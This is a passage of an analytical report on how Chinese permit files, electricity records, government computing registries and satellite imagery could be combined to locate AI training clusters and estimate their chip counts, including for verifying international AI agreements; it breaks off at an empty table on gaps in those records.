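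The project also includes a 1.5-gigawatt wind farm, which Datang planned to connect in September. The data centers buy its electricity through the public grid under contracts with the wind farm. The existing data centers are to use this arrangement all the time, because rewiring them would cost too much. The new ones are to take solar power directly when the sun shines and buy wind power through the grid at other times.

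A meter at the grid connection would therefore record all the electricity used by the existing sites, but could miss some of what the new sites use. If the private lines supplied a third of the 1.55 billion kilowatt-hours, the metered load would average 118 megawatts instead of 177, and an estimate of chips based on the metered yearly total would be a third too low. Night readings would still show the full load, so the monthly peak is a better guide for such sites than the yearly total.

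The solar farm is also connected to the public grid, which helps fill the gap. The grid company can measure how much power the farm sends to the grid, and the operator knows how much the farm generates. The difference is roughly what the data centers and the farm's batteries took directly.

Other permits cover power supplied over private lines. National policy allows a renewable plant to supply a single customer through such a line at up to 220 kV, or 330 kV in some regions, according to a presentation by NR Electric. The developer must file the power plant, the line and the customer's load as one project, and provincial energy and land plans must include it. This filing links a data center to its power source, which a grid connection file may not do. 人民日报海外版 counted only 12 approved projects of this kind for computing facilities in 2026, few enough that an official could still check each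 one by hand.

Power data can also help test a chip count, as Zhongwei's figures show. The city reported 186,000 AI accelerator cards at the end of 2025, averaging about 0.7 PFLOPS each. If each card needed as much power as the Huawei chip, they would draw about 335 megawatts at full power and a PUE of 1.2. That is more than three times the 105 megawatts of existing load in the solar and wind project's plans. Those plans may cover only some of the city's data centers, or many of the cards may have arrived after the planners made their estimate. Idle cards could also explain part of the gap. Meter readings for each site would help settle which explanation is right.

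A data center could avoid the grid meter only by generating all of its own electricity. The rules allow a business to run a power plant for its own site and sell the surplus, but Chinese computing companies generally rely on the public grid. Running the 10,000-chip cluster on solar power alone would take more than 100 megawatts of panels, plus batteries for the night. The panels would cover more than a square kilometer, so land officials would have a record of the site even if the grid company didn't.

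## Government registration, surveys and automatic monitoring of computing capacity

Permit files and electricity meters give only indirect evidence of the chips in a building. Since late 2024, Chinese officials have also asked data center companies what they have installed. They began with forms and in 2026 started connecting the centers to automatic reporting software. Several agencies now run overlapping systems.

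| System | In charge | Coverage | Known chip data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 registration | MIIT | Centers above 100 standard racks | None listed |
| 2025 survey | NDRC, MIIT and NDA | Built, unfinished and planned sites as of 31 March 2025 | Number of chips, domestic share |
| China Computing Power Platform | MIIT | Platforms of all 31 provincial-level regions; key companies by the end of 2026 | None listed |
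| Monitoring and dispatch platform | NDRC and NDA | 1.45 million PFLOPS of AI computing in August 2026 | None listed |
| City platforms | Local governments | Centers that connect | In Xiamen, an ID, brand and model for each chip |

### The 2024 registration

MIIT ordered a national survey of computing resources in 2024 and left the provinces to carry it out. Shanghai gave companies until 13 January 2025 to register each computing center above 100 standard racks separately in an online system, according to 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025), dated 6 January. The city also told them to "update" their figures, so many centers probably had an entry already.

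The registration threshold of 100 standard racks equals 250 kilowatts of IT equipment, enough for about 170 of the Huawei chips in the earlier examples. A cluster of 10,000 such chips is about 60 times the threshold. The energy-conservation review becomes compulsory only at about 460 chips, and because it depends on expected energy use, a developer who forecasts a low load can stay below that level. Registration depends instead on the size of the center, so a half-empty hall is counted at its full size.

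### The 2025 survey

A few months later the NDRC, MIIT and NDA ran a joint survey. Shanghai's version, *关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025), went to telecom operators, cloud companies and other owners of computing facilities. It covered sites that were built, under construction or planned, with all data as of midnight on 31 March 2025. Companies reported their investment, computing power, number of standard racks, share of racks with equipment installed, planned PUE and share of green power. They also had to state how many chips they had and what share was Chinese-made.

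The notice doesn't mention chip models, but an official could often infer them. Suppose a center reports 10,000 chips, 70 percent of them domestic, and 6,540 PFLOPS in total. If the domestic chips are Huawei's Ascend 910C, at about 0.8 PFLOPS each, they provide 5,600 PFLOPS. The other 3,000 chips then provide 940 PFLOPS, or 0.31 each, which matches Nvidia's A100. This calculation narrows the possibilities considerably, but the official would still want to see a purchase record because other mixtures would give the same total.

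Shanghai's notice covers general-purpose and AI computing facilities but leaves out supercomputing, which official plans normally list as a third kind. If other provinces used the same wording, a large AI site that belongs to a supercomputing center, like the one in Zhengzhou, might not have had to answer.

The survey is also out of date. China had 788 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity in June 2025, three months after the survey date, and 2,592 EFLOPS in September 2026, so at least two thirds of the present capacity entered the statistics after the survey. Some of it may appear in the answers as planned sites, but those answers would show only the chips that companies hoped to buy.

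### Automatic monitoring from 2026

In January 2026, MIIT issued a notice to replace periodic surveys with automatic monitoring. The ministry aims to create a single national ledger (一本账) of computing resources, according to its newspaper, 中国电子报 (2026). By the end of 2026, the system should collect data on computing resources from all 31 provincial-level regions and from "key computing companies". The regions and companies join in two batches through the China Computing Power Platform (中国算力平台). MIIT also wants better checks on data quality and more automated analysis.

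The ministry's public summaries omit most of the information needed to judge the program. Neither the newspaper nor CCTV, which reported on the notice the same month, names the key companies or the members of each batch, lists the data fields, or describes the method of checking or any penalty.

Ten provincial-level regions, including Jiangsu, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Ningxia, connected their platforms to the national one in August 2025, before the notice (Zhu, 2025, *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*). Four of the five provinces with the most data center capacity, Hebei, Guangdong, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, were not among them. The plan then was to connect 20 regions, including Guangdong, by the end of 2025 and all 31 by 2028. The January notice brought the final date forward by about two years.

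On 13 September 2026, at an industry conference in Hebei, the organizers announced that the platform now provided unified national monitoring. He Baohong, chief engineer of CAICT, told Xinhua that the platforms of all 31 regions were connected. According to the same report, officials had previously lacked clear totals, and their monitoring had lagged behind construction.

The announcement probably means less than it appears to, because a province can connect its platform before every center in the province has connected to it. Reports from the conference give no number of centers and don't specify whether the key companies, which were half of the January target, have joined. MIIT's plan for 2026 to 2030, published six days earlier, still calls for "full connection" of the platform and more automatic monitoring, according to CCTV's summary. The provincial links were therefore ahead of schedule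 in September, but an unknown amount of work remained below the provincial level.

The platform had also collected billions of monitoring records by September, according to 人民邮电报's *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (2026). A total that large could come from monitoring either whole data centers or individual chips. If 1,000 centers each sent 100 figures every 15 minutes, they would produce 3.5 billion records in a year. A million chips each reporting once an hour would produce 8.8 billion.

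MIIT intends the platform mainly for economic uses. It includes a marketplace where companies can rent computing power, with more than 200 sellers and 2,000 products. 郭 (2026) reported in *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* that He Baohong described the policy as a shift from building computing centers to making sure that companies can find and use them. But 人民邮电报 also lists industry supervision among the uses of the data. MIIT's five-year plan adds routine automatic monitoring of energy efficiency, computing efficiency and green power. If the ministry collects those figures for each site, it will have power and computing data together without waiting for the yearly energy inspection.

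### What a city platform can collect

A technical document from Xiamen, a port city in Fujian, shows how detailed an automatic report can be. *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025) tells computing centers how to send data to the city's computing dispatch platform. Each center reports daily, and the data include:

- for every AI chip, an ID, the brand, the model, the computing power and the server that holds it;
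- for every customer, the company's name, its national registration code and its industry;
- the computing power that each customer rented that day, divided into domestic and Nvidia chips;
- for each customer and each hour, how heavily it used the chips, their memory and the network.

A separate interface collects contract details and files, and has a list of codes for the customer's intended use of the computing. Together, these fields cover nearly everything a compute registry needs, including the tenant, which energy and grid records rarely contain.

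Suppose a company rents 8,000 PFLOPS of domestic computing, or about 10,000 chips, from a center that uses only Ascend 910Cs. If the hourly figures show the chips at 85 percent use day and night for six weeks, with heavy network traffic, the company is very likely training a large model, and an official could find such a customer with one database query.

The format reports use by customer rather than by job, so a hundred small jobs could produce the same average as one large training run. The daily data also don't link customers to particular chips. The chip IDs in the document's examples look like database-assigned numbers, and the format doesn't include the manufacturer's serial number. If a center sold its chips to a buyer in another city, they could reappear there under new IDs, and nobody comparing the two lists would know that they were the same chips.

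The platform's "GPU usage rate" for a whole center is easy to misread because it measures the share of computing capacity that customers have rented. If a center has 100 PFLOPS and rents out 50, the rate is 50 percent, even if the customers leave every chip idle. The hourly customer data measure actual use. National utilization rates would have the same ambiguity if officials compiled them from rental figures.

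The Xiamen document describes what centers should send, but it is not evidence that they send it. It also covers only one city, and nothing public suggests that MIIT requires the same fields nationally. The document does show that a detailed registry is technically simple, because the whole daily report is a set of text lists that a center's management software could produce.

### The NDA's platform

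The NDA runs its own monitoring and dispatch platform, which is still officially a trial. CCPIT reported that at the end of 2025 the platform monitored 1,129 facilities and could send jobs to 110,000 PFLOPS of computing capacity. That was 7 percent of the country's AI computing capacity. Jiangsu alone had 284 data centers in operation, so 1,129 is a small number for the whole country, and the platform probably concentrates on larger facilities.

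Its coverage has not kept up with construction. At the end of March 2026, the platform had connected 1.37 million of China's 1.88 million PFLOPS, or about 72 percent, according to CGTN (2026). By late August it had connected 1.45 million, according to 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026), but the NDA's national total had reached 2.45 million by the end of July. The monitored share had therefore fallen to about 59 percent, unless the August figure was some months old.

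The million PFLOPS outside the platform would be enough for 125 clusters of 10,000 Ascend 910C chips. Much of this capacity is surely in smaller centers, and MIIT's platform may cover some of it. But new sites are the most likely to hold the newest chips, and they seem to be joining slowly.

### Rented computing and companies' own clusters

Many of these systems exist to help customers find computing power to rent. A company that builds a cluster to train its own models has none to rent out, and it is less clear that the company has to join these systems.

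Shanghai's platform, for example, recruits suppliers through a voluntary scheme. In June 2026 the city's data bureau and communications administration issued *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026), which invites suppliers to become partners of the platform. Applicants promise to connect their systems and report the type and scale of their computing, and experts then assess them. The city introduces accepted suppliers to customers and may give them money. An AI developer with a private cluster in Shanghai could choose not to apply. The city may monitor other centers through a different procedure, but the notice doesn't describe one.

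MIIT's plan for linking computing centers has a similar limit. *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025) introduces standard identifiers that record the owner, industry, location, type and specification of computing resources. These would be a good basis for registry entries, but the plan applies to "public computing power" (公共算力), a term it doesn't define. It aims to connect the leading companies' public resources by 2026 and nearly all public computing by 2028. A company's internal training cluster would probably fall outside it. Xiamen's format also has a field for the type of computing pool, fixed as "public".

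Computing resources that do join the network could be monitored very closely. *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, a plan for the network's regional and industry centers, describes gateways that collect real-time operating data from the computing suppliers, platforms, dispatch systems and applications. The application data could show what the computing is used for, although the plan presents the gateways as a safety measure for the network. The government had approved 17 regional centers by June 2026, 郭 reported.

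The January 2026 monitoring program is nominally broader, because it covers "key computing companies" without limiting them to public computing. The text of the notice and the list of companies determine whether ByteDance or Alibaba must report its internal clusters. This is the biggest open question about the system, since such companies probably run many of the largest training jobs.

### Who reports and who checks

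In the surveys, companies report their own figures for the facilities they run or own. Shanghai's 2025 notice makes each company primarily responsible for the accuracy of its figures. Companies had to submit two stamped paper copies and a USB stick by 22 April, five days after the notice was dated, and in principle could not change the figures afterward. Those with many sites may well have copied planned numbers into the form to meet the deadline.

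The city banned false reporting and said it would trace errors and hold people accountable, but it named no fine or other specific penalty. The notice for the 2024 registration doesn't mention penalties at all. Both notices instruct all the relevant companies to take part, so participation sounded compulsory, but a company could not have known what it risked by ignoring them. State-owned telecom operators would be very unlikely to refuse, but a private company might, especially if it had something to hide.

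Companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate their computing capacity. Where local governments subsidize AI computing or have targets to meet, a center gains by counting chips that haven't arrived or by quoting their highest theoretical speed. Xiamen's reporting format tells centers to use the highest figure when a chip's speed is given as a range. A company with Nvidia chips that US export rules bar from China has reason to report fewer of them.

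Automatic reporting removes typing errors and makes it harder to adjust the numbers once a year, but the company still supplies them. In Xiamen, the data center's own software produces the figures, then encrypts and signs them. The signature lets the city confirm who sent a report and that nobody altered it in transit. A center with 10,000 chips could still enter 6,000 in its software and send a report that passes both checks.

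An outside check has to come from someone who has seen the site or its electricity bills. Shanghai's energy inspections could provide one for facilities with more than 800 standard racks. Centers with 100 to 800 racks must register but would not normally undergo that inspection, and each could hold at most about 1,300 of the Huawei chips.

### Do the official totals agree?

The NDA and MIIT publish separate totals, often in different units. The table puts the figures for AI computing on the same scale.

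| Date | MIIT, EFLOPS | NDA, EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | |
| August 2025 | | 780 |
| September 2025 | about 1,050, from the growth rate | |
| December 2025 | | 1,590 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1,880 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | |
| July 2026 | | 2,450 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | |

The two agencies' figures for March 2026 match almost exactly. MIIT's vice minister, Zhang Yunming, gave 1,882 EFLOPS at a press conference, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), and the NDA used 1.88 million PFLOPS at its conference a week later. They probably share a source for that date. On these figures, capacity grew 18 percent in the quarter from 1,590 EFLOPS in December, in line with the quarters that followed. The NDA's July figure is about 6 percent higher than MIIT's figures for June and September would suggest, a small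 difference by comparison.

The jump of about half between September and December 2025 is harder to explain. It is equivalent to adding about 670,000 Ascend 910C chips in three months. The agencies' agreement in March makes a difference in their counting methods a less likely cause than it first seemed. Some of the jump probably reflects better counting of chips that were already running, since it came just after the national survey and during the months when more provinces were due to join MIIT's platform.

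If so, the official growth rates are too high. MIIT reported that capacity in June 2026 was 177 percent higher than a year earlier. Dividing the June 2026 total of 2,185 by 2.77 gives 789, almost exactly the total the ministry published for June 2025. The ministry evidently hadn't revised that earlier total, so any chip that was running in June 2025 but was first counted later appears as growth.

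### Racks without a matching power draw

The rack totals are open to similar doubt, since China's data centers drew an average of only 19 gigawatts in 2025, about half what their official size implies.

Empty racks and lightly loaded servers could explain this without any false reporting. If equipment filled 71 percent of the racks, which is one reading of MIIT's utilization rate for mid-2026, the racks in use in mid-2025 would have drawn about 27 gigawatts at full power, including overhead. The actual average of 19 gigawatts is 71 percent of that, which is plausible for servers that are sometimes idle. This estimate is uncertain because the utilization rate comes from a different year and may not measure the share of racks filled.

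The growth in racks is more suspicious than the total. The count rose from 10.85 million in June 2025 to 13.73 million in December, an increase of 2.88 million racks, or 7.2 gigawatts of IT equipment. If all the AI computing added in those months had come from Ascend 910C chips, the chips would have needed about 1.5 gigawatts, or 600,000 racks. Less efficient chips would have needed more. The rest of the increase must be ordinary servers, new halls still waiting for equipment, or older racks that officials had not counted before.

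Over a longer period, too, electricity use has grown more slowly than the rack count, although the figures allow only a loose comparison. Computing facilities' consumption rose by "more than 10 percent" a year from 2021 to 2025, according to 中国电子报 (2026). From MIIT's count of about 5.2 million at the end of 2021, the number of racks grew by roughly 27 percent a year to the end of 2025. A registry based on rack counts would therefore have shown an expansion that the electricity data only partly support.

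### Who may see the data

Shanghai's 2025 notice forbids companies to leak or sell survey data to "any institution, unit or individual", and threatens serious consequences for anyone caught doing so. It doesn't classify the data as a state secret. The ban applies to the companies that fill in the forms, not to officials, so the three central agencies remain free to share the answers among themselves.

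The notice gives no reason, but commercial secrecy is an obvious one, since competitors would like to know how many chips a cloud company has. US export controls are another likely reason, because each company's chip count and domestic share would show which Chinese companies still depend on Nvidia and by how much. The published national totals don't include the domestic share.

Taken literally, the ban could cover a company's own answers. A data center owner might hesitate to show its form to a bank or a customer, let alone to a foreign researcher trying to check the official totals. The wording probably doesn't stop a company from announcing the size of a new cluster in a press release, as Chinese companies often do, but these announcements include only what the company wants to publicize.

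The data centers' existence is much less secret. Shanghai publishes the names of buildings due for energy inspections, and in 2023 it published the address, rack count and design power of data center projects it had approved. Outsiders can therefore list many of the city's large data centers and estimate their maximum IT load. Only the companies and the agencies that collected the survey data have the chip counts, which would turn those estimates into a registry of computing power.

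## Locating a large training cluster from the combined records

An official who had the chip counts as well as the permits and meter readings could check each against the others. For example, a new data center in the Horinger zone of Inner Mongolia might have an average load of 100 megawatts and a PUE of 1.2, the limit for projects in the computing hubs. It would use 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, or about 108,000 tonnes of coal equivalent (tce), so the regional government would review it before construction. At the higher coefficient, the total would be 263,000 tce, still well below the level at which the NDRC might take over the review.

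### What each record adds

The review file lists the developer, address, planned load and main equipment before construction begins. Plans for liquid cooling or very dense racks would point to AI. A 100-megawatt site with a PUE of 1.2 has about 83 megawatts for IT equipment, enough for 83,000 chips at 1 kilowatt each, about 55,600 of Huawei's Ascend 910C at 1.5 kilowatts, or 42,000 chips at 2 kilowatts. These estimates rely on the developer's own forecast of what it will build.

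The meter at the grid connection shows whether the forecast came true. A site of this size probably has its own substation, and the meter records both peak and average load. If the peak is 115 megawatts, the site never ran more than about 64,000 Ascend 910Cs at full power at once. If the average is 100 megawatts and 910Cs make up the whole IT load, the site needed at least 55,600 of them. This range is narrow, but calculating it requires knowing the type of chip, and the grid company doesn't have that information.

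The operator's report to MIIT would give a measured PUE to replace the assumed one, along with IT electricity use of 730 million kilowatt-hours, the share of GPU servers and the stated use of the computing. A registration entry in the format of the 2025 survey adds the number of chips, the share made in China and the total computing speed. If the entry listed 60,000 domestic chips and 48,000 PFLOPS, the average would be 0.8 PFLOPS per chip, which fits the Ascend 910C. At full power, those chips and their cooling would draw 108 megawatts, so an average draw of 100 megawatts is believable for a busy site.

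The hub plan marks Horinger as a likely place to look and sets the PUE that the developer should have promised, but it adds almost nothing about the site itself.

### When the records disagree

If the registration entry listed only 15,000 chips, they would account for 27 of the 100 megawatts, and it would take about 120,000 ordinary servers to use the rest. If the operator hadn't declared roughly that many servers to MIIT, that would be a reason to visit the site.

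An entry of 120,000 chips would be too high, because that many chips would need 216 megawatts, more than the recorded power supply. Idle chips, undelivered chips or a private line from a solar farm could explain the gap.

Timing is probably the most common cause of a mismatch. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates in *Huawei Horinger* (2026) that Huawei's own data center in the same zone had 42 megawatts of IT power at the end of 2025, 87 megawatts in May 2026 and 170 megawatts in August. An inspection form for 2025, filed on Shanghai's schedule in September 2026, would show at most a quarter of the capacity in place when it was filed, even if every figure on it were correct. An official would have to compare figures for the same date before suspecting anyone of misreporting.

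A mismatch between a permit and aerial photographs can still expose a violation, as one did at xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee. The company had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs showed 35 by April 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12.

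### The cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, according to its technical report. The H800 has the same power rating as the H100. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the server's power. At that rate, the V3 cluster needed about 2.7 megawatts, or 3.3 with cooling at a PUE of 1.25. Running at full power all year, it would use about 3,600 tonnes of coal equivalent (tce).

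| Record | 100-megawatt site | V3-sized cluster on its own site |
|---|---|---|
| Energy-conservation review in Inner Mongolia | Regional file | County file |
| Grid connection | 110 or 220 kV, probably with its own substation | Typically 10 kV, like many factories and malls |
| MIIT energy inspection | Covered as an ultra-large site | Covered only if local officials list it as a major energy user |
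| Siting rules for the hubs | Apply | Rules for large sites don't apply |
| Registration | About 36,000 standard racks | About 1,070 standard racks |

The registration entry is the most useful of these records for finding a small cluster. The registration threshold of 100 standard racks is far below the V3 cluster's size, and an entry listing 2,048 foreign chips with about 2,000 PFLOPS would clearly indicate H100s or H800s. From the power records, the official would get a long list of ordinary businesses. If the cluster occupied one hall of the 100-megawatt site, it would account for about 3 percent of the load and wouldn't have its own review file.

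The training itself used even less energy than the yearly figure. DeepSeek reported 2.79 million chip-hours, equal to about 57 days on the whole cluster. With cooling, the run used roughly 4.5 million kilowatt-hours, or 560 tce. A site that did nothing else that year would have used too little energy to need a review. However, the threshold applies to the energy use a developer expects, and developers don't build data centers for a single run.

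### Chinese models of 2026

Two years later, the clusters were much larger. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, trained its LongCat-2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that this took about 10²⁵ calculations and 33 days. Meituan said its chips had less memory than the H800's 80 gigabytes, so they were not Ascend 910Cs and were probably the older 910B or something similar. If a 910B needs about 0.7 kilowatts including its share of the server, the site drew about 42 megawatts.

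Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, needed more than twice as much computing, about 2.4 × 10²⁵ calculations. Moonshot hasn't published how much training data it used, so Cunningham assumed the same amount as for LongCat. On 50,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips, a run of this size would take roughly 49 days, or between 33 and 146 depending on how efficiently the chips work and how often they fail. With 27,000 chips it would take 90 days. Epoch AI's projection for a building at Horinger that will use these chips implies about 1.8 kilowatts per chip, so 50,000 chips would draw about 108 megawatts with cooling, almost exactly the load of the example site.

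The same run would need far less power on Nvidia's best chips. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 GB300s could in theory finish it in five days, so about 5,000 could do it in seven weeks. At around 2 kilowatts each, the 5,000 chips would draw about 12 megawatts with cooling.

| Training run | Chips | Site load | Yearly energy at that load | Review in Inner Mongolia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 2,048 H800 | 3.3 MW | 3,600 tce | County |
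| LongCat-2.0, 2026 | 50,000 of the 910B class | 42 MW | 45,000 tce | Region |
| K3-sized run on Nvidia chips | 5,000 GB300 | 12 MW | 13,000 tce | Region |
| K3-sized run on Huawei chips | 50,000 Ascend 950DT | 108 MW | 116,000 tce | Region |

China's largest training runs therefore now appear in regional files instead of county ones, which makes them easier for Beijing to find. The shift to domestic chips also makes them easier to find, since these chips use more power for the same work. But according to Cunningham, DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for the most important training. If so, the site that trained a leading model could be one of the smaller entries on a list sorted by megawatts, and an official who started from the top would search many sites of less importance before reaching it.

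### What the power use doesn't reveal

For a large site, the combined records establish the location, the owner, the maximum power and a probable range for the number of chips. They provide much less evidence of what the site is used for. AI and other high-performance computing make up only about 39 percent of China's data center capacity in 2026, according to Rystad's figures in Energy Connects. So without equipment details or a chip count, a new 100-megawatt load is more likely to be ordinary computing.

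A confirmed AI site may not be used for training. DeepSeek is planning a data center of roughly one gigawatt in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, which could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. It would hold at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs. DeepSeek intends to use them for inference and has no current plans to train models on them, TechNode (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg. At 1.8 kilowatts per chip and a PUE of 1.2, they would draw about 350 megawatts. Based on permit and power records, this site would rank near the top of any list of suspected training clusters. A load curve that followed users' waking hours might suggest inference instead, but the pattern would be weaker if DeepSeek filled the quiet hours with other work.

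Training and inference also overlap. Cunningham notes that much of the work done after a model's main training resembles inference, because the model has to generate many possible answers for other software to score.

The tenant is often just as hard to identify. VNET, which rents out data center space, has a campus elsewhere in Ulanqab with an estimated 221 megawatts of IT power, and has described it as a site for large language models that handles training requests. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) names ByteDance as the likely owner and user of the chips but marks both as speculative. Chinese officials could easily find VNET in the grid account and the review file, but to confirm the customer they would need the rental contract or a reporting format as detailed as Xiamen's.

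The size of a single run is also uncertain, because yearly electricity use covers everything the chips did. LongCat's 33-day run would have used around 33 million kilowatt-hours, less than 4 percent of the example site's yearly total. According to Cunningham, the final run may account for a fifth or less of the computing used to develop a model, with the rest going to experiments, smaller test models and later refinement. If a developer spreads one run over several sites, each site's records cover only its part of the work.

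### Matching files from different agencies

An official has to know that the figures belong to the same site before comparing them. The review office files a site under an investment project, the grid company under an account, and MIIT under a company and a data center. Huawei's Horinger campus may well have several entries in each system, because its three zones have separate buildings that opened at different times.

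China's online platform for investment projects generates a common code for each project, and the State Council's 2016 regulations on company investments require government departments to use it in their procedures. In Inner Mongolia, the energy-conservation review runs through this platform. The region's rule also includes a field for the code on the declaration for projects too small to need a review. The code should therefore link the investment approval to the energy file, and probably to the land and environmental files.

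The project code is less useful once the site is running. A grid company asks a large customer for the government's approval of the project, so the code may appear on a document in the company's files, but the company bills by account. The known fields of MIIT's inspection table and of the 2025 survey don't include the code. A tenant that brings its own servers three years later may have no investment project, or one with a different code from the building's.

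The company's national registration code can fill part of this gap. Inner Mongolia's rule requires it on the same declaration, and Xiamen's reporting format includes it for every customer. But large technology companies often build through local subsidiaries with unfamiliar names, so an official would also need ownership records. Addresses help when the code fails, although a dozen buildings on a campus can share one. The same building can also appear under a street address in one file and a lot number in another.

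None of this should stop a determined ministry from locating the largest sites. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimate that there are probably between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, though they warn that they likely missed some in China. Even if China had several hundred, a small team could match the files by hand, using the megawatts as a final check. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, so matching sites the size of the V3 cluster would be slow without a code that all the agencies share. It would also depend on files held by county offices.

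### What outsiders can find with satellites and permits

Researchers without access to Chinese government files have to start with what is visible from outside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes finding candidate sites through news reports, company announcements and other databases, then looking for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. Chinese substations are harder to recognize than American ones because they are often inside a rectangular building. The researchers count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat these can remove, and calculate the IT power from that. They then infer the number of chips from the IT power and the types of chip the owner probably had at the time.

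The cooling model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of other figures where Epoch AI had them for comparison. The group expects 80 percent of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the example site, with 83 megawatts of IT load, that gives a range of 60 to 117 megawatts, or 40,000 to 78,000 Ascend 910Cs. An official with the meter readings and the measured PUE could estimate power much more accurately, but would be just as unsure of the chip type.

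Larger errors happen when the researchers misidentify the equipment. They first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Some of Amazon's buildings hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious cooling equipment outside. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the range for xAI's Colossus was 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

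Cooling equipment can help identify the AI buildings within a campus. At Huawei's Horinger campus, the western and southern zones have the cooling capacity of AI buildings, but the northern zone doesn't. Epoch AI could leave the northern zone out of its estimate of about 81,000 H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match the site's computing speed. A grid meter for the whole campus would have combined all three zones. According to Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, the site has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

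The estimate still depends partly on Chinese records. Epoch AI estimated when one building would open from a local government notice that it had passed its completion filing in September 2026. For a future building, it reduced the planned number of chips to match the area's reported rack occupancy of about 76 percent. If Chinese officials stopped publishing such notices, outsiders would lose their best evidence of what happens between satellite images.

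Outside estimates can also help check official totals. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's campus had about 41,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026, or roughly 40 EFLOPS in the official unit. That would be a third of the AI computing that 廉 reported for Hohhot that month. The share is plausible given the other large clusters there, though the city's figure may date from earlier.

Satellite images are better for monitoring known sites than for finding new ones. The Federation of American Scientists found them well suited to tracking construction, where changes are spread over a large area, but poor for tracking work inside a finished building. In April 2025, a company announced that the steel structure of its new data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, was complete, but images from that month showed unfinished foundations. Chinese review offices rely on developers to report their progress, and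 regular satellite images would be a cheap way to check those reports.

Public lists are far from complete. Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites it lists are in the United States, and the group acknowledges that it misses many below 100 megawatts. Energy Connects reported that the statistics company Statista counts 369 data centers in China, but Jiangsu province alone has 284.

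### How small a site can researchers detect?

Research on international AI agreements usually assumes that inspectors must find sites that their owners or government might prefer to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals and examines how well each detection method works as sites get smaller. It concludes that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, where the cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. At a tenth of that size, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and at a hundredth, the whole data center fits in a shipping container.

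The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single test of software that sorts satellite images into data centers and other buildings. The software identified every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The largest was almost exactly the size of the V3 cluster. Four misses are too few to set a firm limit, and intelligence agencies may do better.

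Chinese chips should make detection somewhat easier because they use more power for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's figures for the Huawei and VNET sites imply 1.8 to 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent, so 10,000 H100-equivalents of Ascend chips need 18 to 21 megawatts. This advantage will shrink as chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that computing per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year, so after three years a site with the same power could do four times as much computing.

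Power records are less useful for finding small data centers, for a similar reason. Few customers draw 10 megawatts around the clock, but a 100-kilowatt data center is hard to pick out among millions of shops and offices. Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that inspectors need the utility's cooperation to use these records, while any country can use satellites. Beijing owns the grid companies, so it would have little trouble getting that cooperation. The two researchers do not rule out that an owner could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents through active concealment, although they think the upper end would be difficult.

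Other proposals would add records that Chinese permit files lack. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would start with chip makers' and distributors' sales records from the previous few years, and inspectors would check samples. Beijing could ask Huawei for the same records, which would identify the type of chip and the first buyer, two of the weakest points in the example of the 100-megawatt site. The proposal also says that large sites are hard to hide because their power lines are visible from space, and that probably none currently run on buried lines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes, however, that a military reactor like those on aircraft carriers could secretly supply up to a few hundred megawatts.

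*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends comparing a building with its design documents to rule out hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. The check before a Chinese site opens could allow a similar comparison. In Shaanxi, officials would do this check at the example site, which is just above the 100,000 tce line, but not at a LongCat-sized site.

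## How small, divided or disguised clusters escape the records

Some training clusters are missing from the records because no rule requires anyone to report them. Others are recorded under descriptions that are outdated or were never accurate. The table groups these gaps by cause and gives the largest cluster that each could plausibly hide from an official in Beijing searching the records. Sizes are rough counts of Huawei Ascend 910C chips running at full power.

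| Gap | Record that fails | Record that might still catch it | Largest plausible cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
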